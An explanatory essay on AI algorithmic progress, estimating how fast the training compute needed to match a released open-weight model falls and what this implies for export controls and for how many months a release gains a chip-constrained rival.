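# Algorithmic progress and how long the compute embodied in a released AI model stays valuable

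## What it means for a model to embody compute, and how that compute can lose value

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. Developers achieve it by finding better training methods and data. It bears on a dispute over how much a developer gives away by releasing a model. Training a leading model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for months and produces a file that anyone can copy. Publishing the file gives every recipient the product of all that computation. But if an equally capable model soon takes far less computation to train, some recipients may have gained only what they could soon have made themselves.

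### Training, weights and release

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which word is likely to come next. It does this through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. Training runs text through the program, compares each prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the weights hold what the model has learned. Further training on instructions, worked problems and people's judgements of its answers then turns the model into an assistant.

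Researchers measure this effort in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and call a model's total its training compute. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the program does one multiplication and one addition per weight, then about four more operations per weight to work out the adjustments, so training takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of a family of models it released that year, gives 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest model. Six times the product of those numbers is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports.

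A run of 10^26 FLOP is a convenient yardstick. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by the American company NVIDIA. NVIDIA lists its speed at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers as zeros. Ordinary training gets half the listed speed, or about 10^15 a second. Even this is a ceiling, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another: Meta used up to 16,000 H100s at once and got 38 to 43% of the ceiling out of them. At 40%, over 100 days of 86,400 seconds each, the sum is

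10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

For the richest developers, 29,000 H100s is no longer a large number. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, about fifty times as many. But needing 29,000 is a serious obstacle for a developer that cannot buy such chips freely.

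At two bytes per weight, the finished file for the largest Llama 3 model takes up about 810 gigabytes. It fits on a single hard drive or in the memory of 16 H100s, while training it took 16,000 H100s.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Although such models are often called open source, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the two because developers who publish weights usually withhold the training code and data. Recipients therefore get the result of the training but not the means to repeat it. Open-weight releases now include models close to the frontier. According to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), independent measures placed Kimi K3 within one generation of the leading American models when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it on July 16, 2026, and Moonshot published the weights eleven days later.

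### The argument from embodied compute

The compute embodied in a set of weights is the compute used to train them. Someone who downloads a model trained with 10^26 FLOP benefits from the work of 29,000 chips running for 100 days, without needing to own, rent or smuggle any of them.

This matters because governments restrict access to the chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, partly to keep Chinese developers, and through them the Chinese military, from training the most capable models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, explained the reasoning most plainly in a 2025 rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The bureau argued that producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months, so a country without the chips cannot make its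 own, and letting it have the weights would give it what the chip controls were meant to deny. The bureau applied this argument only to unpublished weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, in a press release cited in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), but the argument does not depend on the rule being in force. It applies more strongly to an open release than to a theft, because a release makes the weights available to everyone at once.

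Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, reach the same point from the economics of training. In their model, developers with small budgets can use only the abilities they can afford to train for, and published weights are one of the few ways around that limit. Having the weights also allows more than using a chatbot does. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that a holder of the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it, or study it to build a competitor.

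A person can accept most of this without wanting to stop releases. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said in July 2026 that China cannot build models more powerful than American ones without American chips, and urged tighter controls on those chips. In the same statement, it denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models. It worried most that an authoritarian state would train a powerful model for its own army and police, which could happen whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

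### The reply from depreciation

The bureau wrote that more training compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture", but its argument is weak here because methods change. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train will always embody that much compute, but its replacement compute, meaning the training compute needed today to make an equally capable model, keeps falling.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. Better methods first let the large investor train a model with some new ability. As methods keep improving, the company can train a model with the same ability, and eventually the individual can too, without anyone having released a model. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the interval before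 others can reproduce an ability a "critical period" and expect it to be short.

Applied to open weights, the reply is that a release may help a compute-constrained rival only briefly. Such a rival is a developer whose largest possible training run is much smaller than the leaders' runs. Suppose its limit is 10^25 FLOP. It cannot train the equal of a model that embodies 10^26 FLOP on the day that model is released, but it could do so without help once replacement compute has fallen tenfold. The release gives it such a model earlier, which is a small benefit if the gap is only a few months. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar argument about chip controls, that laboratories short of hardware adapt by making their methods more efficient. It notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek produced highly competitive open-weight models despite the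 controls, but acknowledges that the controls do limit Chinese companies' computing power.

The reply depends on more than a fast average rate of progress. The rival must also know the improved methods, which developers increasingly keep secret. In 2025 the bureau gave proprietary methods as one reason the best closed models were ahead of the best open ones. The methods must also work at the size of training run the rival can afford. Finally, the months gained must be too few to matter for what the rival would do with them, and how many months matter is different for a company selling software than for an army.

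### What counts as algorithmic progress

Epoch AI explains the idea in its newsletter with a graph that has training compute on the horizontal axis and ability on the vertical. A given set of methods traces a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, so the same ability takes less compute. If the old method would have needed four times as much compute as the new one to reach some level, the efficiency gain is fourfold. The new line is also higher than the old one, so a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model. Pilz and colleagues call the reduction in compute the access effect, because it lets more developers reach a given level. They call the increase in capability the performance effect, because it improves what every developer can make, including the leaders.

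Cheaper chips lower the price of a FLOP but don't change the number of FLOP needed. A rival with plenty of money but few chips gains little when the chips it isn't allowed to buy get cheaper, whereas a method that needs fewer operations helps it directly.

Some of the gains are algorithmic in the everyday sense. Around 2017 researchers began to replace an older language model design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which turns added compute into ability more efficiently. Better data also counts under the definition, because it too reduces the compute needed to reach a given ability. Under the six-FLOP rule, a token takes the same compute to process whether it comes from a physics textbook or a website's cookie notice, but the model learns far more from the textbook. A developer that removes the cookie notices saves the compute that training on them would have used.

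Meta did nearly this for Llama 3. It deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents, which removed menus and cookie warnings (along with some good text), and found strong improvements. It also used Llama 2 to judge whether documents met a quality standard, then trained small classifiers that needed little compute to imitate those judgements across the whole collection. The model's design barely changed from Llama 2, and Meta credits the gains mainly to better and more varied data and a larger training run. Epoch AI suspects that most measured progress may come from data, and so calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, though it admits that the available explanations are not fully satisfactory.

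Meta used practice problems from two mathematics tests in the last stage of training a model with 8 billion weights, and the model's scores on those tests rose by 24.0% and 6.4%. The same treatment barely helped the model with 405 billion weights. A change in training data may therefore save compute on small models but not on large ones, and it may raise scores on a particular test without improving general ability.

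Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for 3% of the teacher's training compute. This huge apparent fall in replacement compute was possible only because the teacher existed and its maker had published it. If rivals reach an old level with little compute by learning from released models, their success is partly an effect of release and is poor evidence that they would have got there as soon without a release.

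### What loses value, and what does not

When people say that a released model loses value, they may mean that it saves its holder less compute, that it no longer puts its holder ahead of others, or that it has become less capable. Each of these has a different cause, and only the compute savings and the lead shrink, while the model's capabilities stay the same.

The saving for developers that might train their own model shrinks as the compute needed to train a replacement falls. The depreciation reply is about this saving.

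A model loses its lead when newer models overtake it. The value of a lead depends on what models competitors have. In trading or litigation, where one side gains by beating the other, the second-best model may be worth little. In a task where performance has a ceiling, being overtaken may never reduce a model's value. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a better one hardly helps anybody. The bureau relied on the idea of a lost lead when it exempted unpublished models weaker than the best open-weight model, reasoning that nobody would have reason to steal them.

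A released model can fall behind newer models and still save the people who download it as much compute as it did at release. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If developers only enlarged their training runs and never improved their methods, new models would still overtake old ones, but training an equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP model would still take 10^26 FLOP. A rival short of chips would save that full amount by downloading the model.

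The model's absolute capabilities do not decay. The largest Llama 3 model solved 73.8% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, when Meta tested it in 2024, and anyone who kept the weights can get the same score now. Its knowledge of events stops at the end of 2023, but its skills are intact, and an owner can add to them by further training. A developer also cannot take back published weights. For this reason, the bureau warned that a terrorist group with a copy of an advanced model's weights might permanently have the model's full abilities.

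Suppose a developer releases a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train and that can guide an unskilled person through breaking into a certain kind of computer system. Better methods later reduce replacement compute to 10^25 FLOP, so 2,900 chips could do in 100 days what once took 29,000. The leading companies also now sell models that are much better at the same work. The old weights now save a rival a tenth as much compute as they did at first, and they give it no advantage over anyone who has the newer models. But someone who kept the weights can still use them to break into any system of that kind that has not changed since.

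A model whose abilities stay the same can do less harm once the world has prepared for them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models to find and fix software flaws before people with weaker models exploit them. They doubt this would work in biology, where a somewhat weaker model might help design a toxin that even a very good model cannot easily find a cure for.

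The reply that a released model's compute loses value over time is weakest for people who were never going to train a model themselves. A group with sixteen H100s can run a model the size of the largest Llama 3, but training a 10^26 FLOP model on those chips would take about 500 years. Even if the compute needed to train an equivalent model fell tenfold, it would still take about 50 years.

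## Theory: how fast replacement compute falls and how many months a release gains

Three things determine how many months a release gains a compute-constrained rival: how far behind the rival is on release day, how quickly better methods lower replacement compute, and how quickly the rival's own training runs grow.

### From a yearly rate to a halving time

Suppose a model takes C FLOP to train, and better methods divide the compute needed for an equal model by a factor g every year. After t years the replacement compute is

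R(t) = C / g^t.

If C is 10^26 FLOP and g is 10, an equal model takes 10^25 FLOP after one year and 10^24 after two. To find the halving time, set g^t equal to 2 and take natural logarithms (written ln). This gives

halving time = 12 · ln 2 / ln g months,

which is 7.6 months if g is 3, 3.6 months if g is 10 and 2.0 months if g is 60. Published estimates cover about that whole range. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares an older figure of 3 with new estimates of 16 to 60.

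Progress is less smooth than the formula implies. Pilz and colleagues point out that efficiency usually improves in separate steps, such as the invention of residual connections, a design change in image classifiers. Replacement compute stays flat for a while and then drops, and g is an average over many drops. A rival waiting for one particular drop may therefore wait a longer or shorter time than the formula gives.

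### Months gained

Let the rival's largest possible run on release day be k times smaller than the run that produced the released model, so that the rival can spend C/k FLOP. Let that limit grow by a factor c each year as the rival adds chips. After t years it can spend (C/k) · c^t, and it can train the released model's equal once this amount reaches the replacement compute:

(C/k) · c^t = C / g^t.

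C cancels, which leaves (g · c)^t = k. Taking logarithms and converting years to months gives

months gained = 12 · ln k / (ln g + ln c).

The size of the released model does not matter by itself. Only its ratio to the rival's largest run does. For a rival whose largest run is ten times smaller (k = 10), the formula gives these values:

| Yearly efficiency factor g | Halving time, months | Months gained if the rival's limit stays fixed (c = 1) | Months gained if the limit grows 2.5-fold a year (c = 2.5) |
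|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 | 25 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 12 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

A tenfold gap is realistic for some rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. A company's total spending is only a rough guide to the size of its largest training run, but it suggests the order of magnitude.

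The column for c = 1 fits a rival that export controls prevent from adding any chips. The value c = 2.5 comes from Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, so it fits a rival that keeps a constant share of world sales. A rival with a fixed dollar budget and unrestricted access to chips falls in between. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, and setting c = 1.49 gives 10.2 months at g = 10.

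Faster progress shortens the rival's wait, but the effect shrinks as g rises. If the rival's compute limit is fixed, raising g from 3 to 10 shortens the wait by 13 months, while raising it from 20 to 60 shortens it by only two and a half. Buying chips helps the rival most when methods improve slowly. Expanding its compute 2.5-fold a year nearly halves the wait at g = 3 but shortens it by little more than a month at g = 60.

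If the rival's largest run is a hundred times smaller instead of ten, every figure for months gained doubles, because ln 100 is twice ln 10. At g = 10 with a fixed limit, the release is then worth 24 months. The logarithm gives odd results for very small developers. In 100 days, a group with sixteen H100s can do a run about 1,800 times smaller than 10^26 FLOP. By the formula, it would catch up in 39 months at g = 10, if progress kept that pace and the new methods worked just as well on sixteen chips.

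The weights still have some value on the day the rival catches up. Training an equal model would then take the rival's entire largest run, so having the weights frees all of that compute for something else. A year later, with g = 10 and c = 2.5, an equal model would take only a twenty-fifth of the rival's largest run, so the weights would save it very little compute.

### Learning the methods and running the training

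A real rival would take longer than the table gives, because it has to learn the improved methods and then carry out the training. Suppose it learns every method L months after the leaders start using it. The wait then grows by

L · ln g / (ln g + ln c) months.

With a fixed compute limit, the added time is L. With a growing limit it is less, because the chips the rival adds in the meantime make up for part of the delay. At g = 10 and c = 2.5, learning everything six months late adds 4.3 months.

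The rival's training run adds its full length to the months gained, because the rival has no model until the run ends. A 100-day run adds 3.3 months. With the run included, the total in the case just given is 16.2 months, nearly twice the 8.6 in the table.

A rival short of chips could start sooner and train for longer, but this helps only up to a point if it must settle its methods before the run begins. At g = 10, a month of waiting cuts the compute needed by about 17%. Adding a month to a three-month run raises the compute used by a third, so it beats waiting, but adding a month to a ten-month run raises it by only a tenth. With a fixed number of chips, the rival finishes soonest if the run lasts 12 / ln g months, which is about eleven months at g = 3 and five at g = 10. Epoch AI likewise expects that runs longer than about nine months won't be worthwhile, and that leading developers will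 reach that length around 2027 if current trends continue.

R(t) covers only the final training run, but developers also spend compute on experiments before it. Epoch AI reasons that a follower should need fewer experiments than a leader and could put more of its research compute into training. MiniMax's spending fits this, but that of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) does not. With only three companies to compare, Epoch AI considers the evidence inconclusive. A rival that needs many experiments of its own can't put as much compute into its largest run as its chip count suggests, so its k is larger.

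### Why better methods help the leaders too

Months gained compares the rival with one fixed model, while that model's developer keeps improving. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, worked out the consequences for training data before anyone applied the idea to compute. They wrote a system's performance as a function f(d) of the amount of data d. Performance rises with d, but eventually by less and less. A better method can be represented by replacing f(d) with f(a · d), where a is greater than 1, so that every developer does as well as if it had a times as much data. The access effect and the performance effect both follow from this, with data in place of compute.

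Pilz and colleagues applied this to compute. In their version, performance depends on the number of operations, which depends on the money invested and the price of chips. Over time, the same number of operations yields more performance, and the same money buys more operations. If the multiplier a is g^t, the access effect is the fall in R(t). The performance effect is that a leader who uses the same C FLOP every year gets, after t years, a model that would have taken C · g^t FLOP with the old methods.

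Pilz and colleagues consider a large investor, a company and an individual, each with a constant budget. By the time the company can match the investor's first new ability, the investor has advanced further. Heim and Pilz illustrate a case in which the investor already has a second, more dangerous ability by then. If everyone's methods improve at the same steady rate, the company stays the same number of months behind for as long as it trains its own models, because the ratio between the budgets never changes. Pilz and colleagues then drop the assumption of constant budgets. Large investors have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens the gap.

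How much a leader gains depends on the kind of progress. Epoch AI argues that distillation has mostly an access effect, because it reproduces abilities that some model already has. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, matched or beat the largest Llama 3 with about a tenth of the compute. Epoch expects its main design changes, unlike distillation, to improve performance even in training runs larger than any yet attempted. A leader that adopts those changes gets a better model from its large run, which gives it a reason to make the run larger still. If most progress were distillation, old models would come to take little compute to replace, but the best models would hardly improve.

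### Why a stream of releases keeps its recipient ahead

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a new model every s months, and each release gives the rival a model T months ahead of anything it could train itself. That lead shrinks by a month every month, to T − s just before the next release, so it never reaches zero if releases are less than T months apart. For example, if each release gains the rival 12 months and a new one appears every six, the rival always has a model between six and 12 months ahead of what it could train.

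The depreciation reply is therefore correct about any single release but misleading about a series. If the developer skips one model in the six-monthly series, the rival waits at most six more months for the next one, so each release matters little when judged alone. But if the developer ends the series, the rival loses its whole lead within a year and does not get it back.

T stays the same from one release to the next only if the released models' training runs and the rival's grow at the same rate. If the publisher keeps up with the 5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds for leading language models, and the rival's limit grows 2.5-fold, k doubles every year. At g = 10, each doubling adds 2.6 months, so yearly releases starting from k = 10 gain 8.6, 11.2 and 13.8 months. It is uncertain whether the gap will keep widening. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that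 OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but cautions that this is too little evidence for a stable trend.

Leicht's *Cut Off* makes a similar point about buyers of model access. His example is Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected companies. He writes that better efficiency may make Mythos's abilities very cheap within a year, but it will not make the next Mythos cheaper than the first, since the best models keep getting more expensive. A company that needs the best model, perhaps because its attackers have it, gains little when last year's becomes cheap. The same is true of a rival developer in a contest where only the newest models count, and a series of releases is worth far more to that developer than one would expect from the individual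 models.

### The argument that small budgets catch up anyway

A lead of several months is worth having only if the newer model is noticeably better. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that eventually the newer model will not be noticeably better. They expect "meek" models, which are trained on small budgets, to approach the best models because each further multiplication of compute improves a model less.

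Their measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a base model predicts unseen text. They use a formula that other researchers fitted to training runs:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 · C^(−0.155).

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Halving the rest takes about 90 times as much compute.

Gundlach and colleagues model two developers who each start with $1,000 of compute, which the model assumes was enough for a leading system in 2017. One keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year. Both benefit from better methods (a factor of 2.8 a year) and cheaper computation (1.4 a year). In this model, the gap in loss between the two developers' systems widens to 0.20 after a little over three years, then narrows to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year, the larger developer is spending about 340,000 times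 as much as the smaller one.

The timing is sensitive to the loss formula. With an older formula, in which loss falls more slowly as compute grows, they estimate that the gap is widest at about ten years. They call the period of large advantage a "governance window", because regulators need to deal with only a few developers while it lasts.

The same model gives almost the opposite picture when the gap is measured in months. Effective compute, which includes gains from better methods, grows 3.9-fold a year for the smaller developer and 14-fold for the larger one. The smaller developer does not reach the larger one's year-ten level until year 19, and the wait is longer for later models. Gundlach and colleagues do not dispute this lag, but claim that being nine years behind matters little once the two developers' models predict text almost equally well.

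*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether it matters depends on what people want the models to do. In the paper's simple account, a model's error rate falls with compute in the same way as the reducible part of the loss. A rival that always has a tenth of the leader's effective compute therefore always has an error rate about 1.43 times the leader's (10^0.155). When the leader fails on 1% of steps, the rival fails on 1.43%. When the leader has improved to 0.1%, the rival is at 0.143%, and the difference looks negligible.

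Now suppose that a task has many steps and fails if any step fails. At the earlier date, the leader's model has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and the rival's model has an even chance of finishing one of 48. At the later date, the lengths are 693 and 484 steps. The gap between the leader's model and the rival's has shrunk tenfold when measured by error rate but grown tenfold when measured by task length.

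Fogelson and colleagues prove a general rule for two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates. The gap between them always closes eventually on a measure with a ceiling, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. If a measure has no ceiling and grows in a regular way, the gap closes only when the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so more compute adds nothing to a program's results against people, but a stronger program can still beat a weaker one.

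Some dangerous abilities have a threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the main steps of making a weapon. Fogelson and colleagues expect small developers to cross such thresholds eventually, so limits on compute can only delay them. For these abilities, the right measure of what a release gives away is how many months sooner a rival crosses the threshold. Other quantities, such as the number of targets an attacker can reach, may have no ceiling. A rival that trains its own models may stay behind on these indefinitely, but a stream of releases removes that disadvantage.

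Gundlach and colleagues doubt that their result holds once models learn from trial and error or from text written by other models, because developers then change what a model learns as well as how well it learns it. They add that a tiny difference in average loss can hide a large difference in skill. Very little of the text people write is arithmetic, so a model that cannot add has only a slightly higher average loss. These limits are serious because reasoning models get much of their ability from trial-and-error training.

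### Where the calculation can fail

The formula for months gained assumes that g is the same for every developer and every size of training run, regardless of which models others have already published. None of these assumptions is quite true, and each probably makes the formula understate a release's value.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls it "clearly false" that all laboratories have equally good methods and data at any given time. Suppose the rival's methods need three times as much compute as the leader's on release day. A tenfold shortfall in compute then has the effect of a thirtyfold one, and at g = 10 with a fixed limit the release is worth 17.7 months instead of 12. A 5.7-month delay in learning the leader's methods has the same effect, so a careful estimate counts only one of them. The rival may also improve more slowly from year to year. Fogelson and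 colleagues accept that secrecy could slow small developers substantially, although in their model any steady shared progress eventually closes the gap on measures with a ceiling.

A method may also save more compute in large runs than in small ones, so g in the formula has to be the rate of improvement at the run size the rival can afford. If methods improve tenfold a year in the largest runs but only threefold in the rival's, the release is worth 25 months rather than 12. For this reason, the 39-month estimate for the group with sixteen H100s is not very reliable.

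The hardest problem is that past releases affect g, because developers can distil earlier models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* deliberately counts the resulting savings as progress. That is reasonable for predicting how much compute an old ability will need, because developers will go on using whatever models they can get. But measuring how much a release helped a rival requires the rate at which the rival would have progressed without it. If replacement compute falls tenfold a year when developers can learn from released models, but would fall only fivefold without them, a release to a rival with a tenth of the compute and no new chips is worth 17 months. Using the observed tenfold rate in the formula would give 12 months instead.

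## Statistical estimates from catalogues of released models

The yearly factor g largely determines how many months a release is worth. Researchers cannot observe g directly, so they infer it from catalogues that list each released model's release date, training compute and test results. Some fit a formula in which ability depends on compute and date, and count any improvement that compute does not explain as algorithmic progress. Others pick a level of ability and track over time the least compute that any model has needed to reach it.

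### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Most later work starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of weights N and the number of tokens D in its training text:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss that no model can avoid. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make each weight and each token more effective by a constant percentage every year. After t years, N in the formula becomes N · e^(n·t) and D becomes D · e^(d·t), where n and d measure how fast methods improve. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so better methods multiply effective compute by g = e^(n+d) every year. For example, if better methods doubled the effectiveness of both weights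 and tokens every 16 months, replacement compute would halve every eight months.

A computer then searches for the values of A, B, α, β, n and d that best reproduce the recorded losses. Ho and colleagues gathered over 400 models tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text, and had all the numbers the formula needs for 231 of them. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting the losses of models left out of the fit. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. This rate makes g about 2.8, which later writers round to 3.

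That figure is now out of date. The data stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They leave out post-training, the later work on instructions and practice problems that gives current models much of their skill. The interval was also too narrow. With updated data, Epoch AI gives a range of 1.5 to 64 a year for the same study. The old numbers are still in use, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* took its range of 2 to 6 a year from a 2024 study, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, still used 3 as the lower end of a range that reached 60.

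### From predicting text to completing tasks

A rival developer wants a model that can do useful work, which loss on Wikipedia articles measures only indirectly. Tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming come closer, but the best models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, so no single test can compare models over a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into a single scale. It assigns each model a capability and each test a difficulty, so that a model scores 50% on a test when the two are equal. It fits these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and keeps it up to date.

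They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b.

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g = e^(Δb/k).

To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe, and which therefore differed mainly in compute. They had enough data for three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

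The estimate of g depends heavily on k. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a g of 4, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Capability rose less with compute in the Llama 3.1 family, which leaves more of the general improvement to be explained by better methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference between the families and trusted the Llama 3.1 result less, but saw no strong reason to drop it. They also tried estimating k from every model with known compute, which lowered g to 2.7. That number is probably too low because larger models tend to be newer, so some of the benefit of better methods is counted as a benefit of compute.

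Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the length of tasks instead. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated from the Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model families that doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37% if methods stay the same. Growth of 3.3-fold a year would therefore take about 14-fold yearly growth in effective compute. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for better methods.

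Their interval runs from about 2 to 37. The estimate usefully includes some gains from post-training, but the 37% comes from only two families, and one of them is Llama 3.1, for which Ho and colleagues got a very different result than for its predecessors.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates g without a formula for how compute produces ability. Scher used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and models' scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For a given score, such as 30, he took the models that had reached it and kept each one that had used less training compute than any released before it. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these models' training compute against their release dates. The slope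 gives g for that score. He repeated this at every fifth point of the index, using models released from 2023 to 2025.

The least compute used to reach scores of 30, 35 and 40 fell by factors of 17, 26 and 16 a year. The factors at other scores varied widely: 9 at a score of 20, 210 at 25, about 30,000 at 45 and 2 at 50. The median was 16. Scher also calculated a weighted average of 57, giving more weight to the scores whose results he trusted and none to scores of 50 and above. Leaving out the score of 45 reduces the weighted average to about 25.

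Ho and colleagues did a similar exercise in an appendix to their 2025 paper. Their lines gave yearly factors between 2 and 400, with a median of about 10. They considered these estimates less reliable than their fitted formula because each line had few models. Scher disagreed, pointing out that the value of k in the formula came from just 12 models in three families.

Both then gave personal judgements that went beyond their calculations. Scher expects a factor of 20 over the next year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, estimated a factor of about 10 a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and expected to change his mind about the exact number, but he thought it unlikely to be a coincidence that such different methods all gave a gain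 of several times a year.

The last column of the table applies the formula for months gained to a rival whose largest run is a tenth the size of the released model's and who cannot add chips.

| Estimate | Yearly factor g | Range | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024: scaling law with a time term | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%, updated data) | 25 |
| Whitfill and colleagues: time horizon | 3.5 | 2 to 37 (95%) | 22 |
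| Ho and colleagues, 2025: capability scale | 6 | 1 to 50 (across families) | 15 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025: lines | 10 | 2 to 400 (across levels) | 12 |
| Scher: lines, median | 16 | 2 to 30,000 (across levels) | 10 |
| Scher: lines, weighted average | 57 | as above | 7 |
| Scher: overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) | 9 |
| Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter: overall guess | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | 12 |

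Ho's central estimate implies that a release saves this rival a year, but his range runs from seven to 40 months. The depreciation reply is strong near the low end of that range, but at 40 months a developer could release several generations of models before the rival could train one as good as the first.

Ho also found his own central guess, a factor of 10 a year, hard to believe at first. It implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later with a broadly similar design. He is not sure that better data and changes that help more in larger training runs fully account for the gain.

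### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The estimates differ partly because some measure catch-up progress and others measure frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the minimum compute needed to reach an already achieved capability falls. Frontier progress is how much improved methods raise the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. A line fitted through the models that use the least compute to reach a given capability measures catch-up progress. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well the leading models would have performed with today's compute and older methods. Nobody trains such models at full size, so researchers estimate their performance by extrapolating a formula beyond the data.

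Matching an existing model can be faster than reaching a new level because the developer knows that the level is reachable, and may have read how the leader got there or be able to train on the leader's outputs. But Scher also describes how methods could matter more at the frontier. If extra compute brings the leaders only small improvements, a better method may help them as much as an enormous increase in compute would.

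*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions from many subjects. The top score, corrected for lucky guesses, rose from 30% for a Llama 2 model to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between those two models, which was enough in the paper's analysis to explain the whole improvement. But the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell. Among major developers, the minimum fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for a Google model to 10^21.4 for NVIDIA's Minitron 4B, or by a factor of at least 6 a year over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or by a factor of more than 60 a year.

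These falls overstate what a developer could do without a stronger model to draw on. NVIDIA made Minitron by cutting down a larger model it had already trained, and the figure of 10^21.4 leaves out the larger model's compute. Scher includes models that draw on stronger ones in this way. For their main 2025 estimate, Ho and colleagues excluded such models where they could identify them, though including them only changed the factor from 6 to 5.

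The number of months a rival saves by downloading a released model depends on catch-up progress, because the rival would otherwise have to reach the same level itself. Frontier progress determines how long the model keeps its lead before the publisher and other leading developers surpass it.

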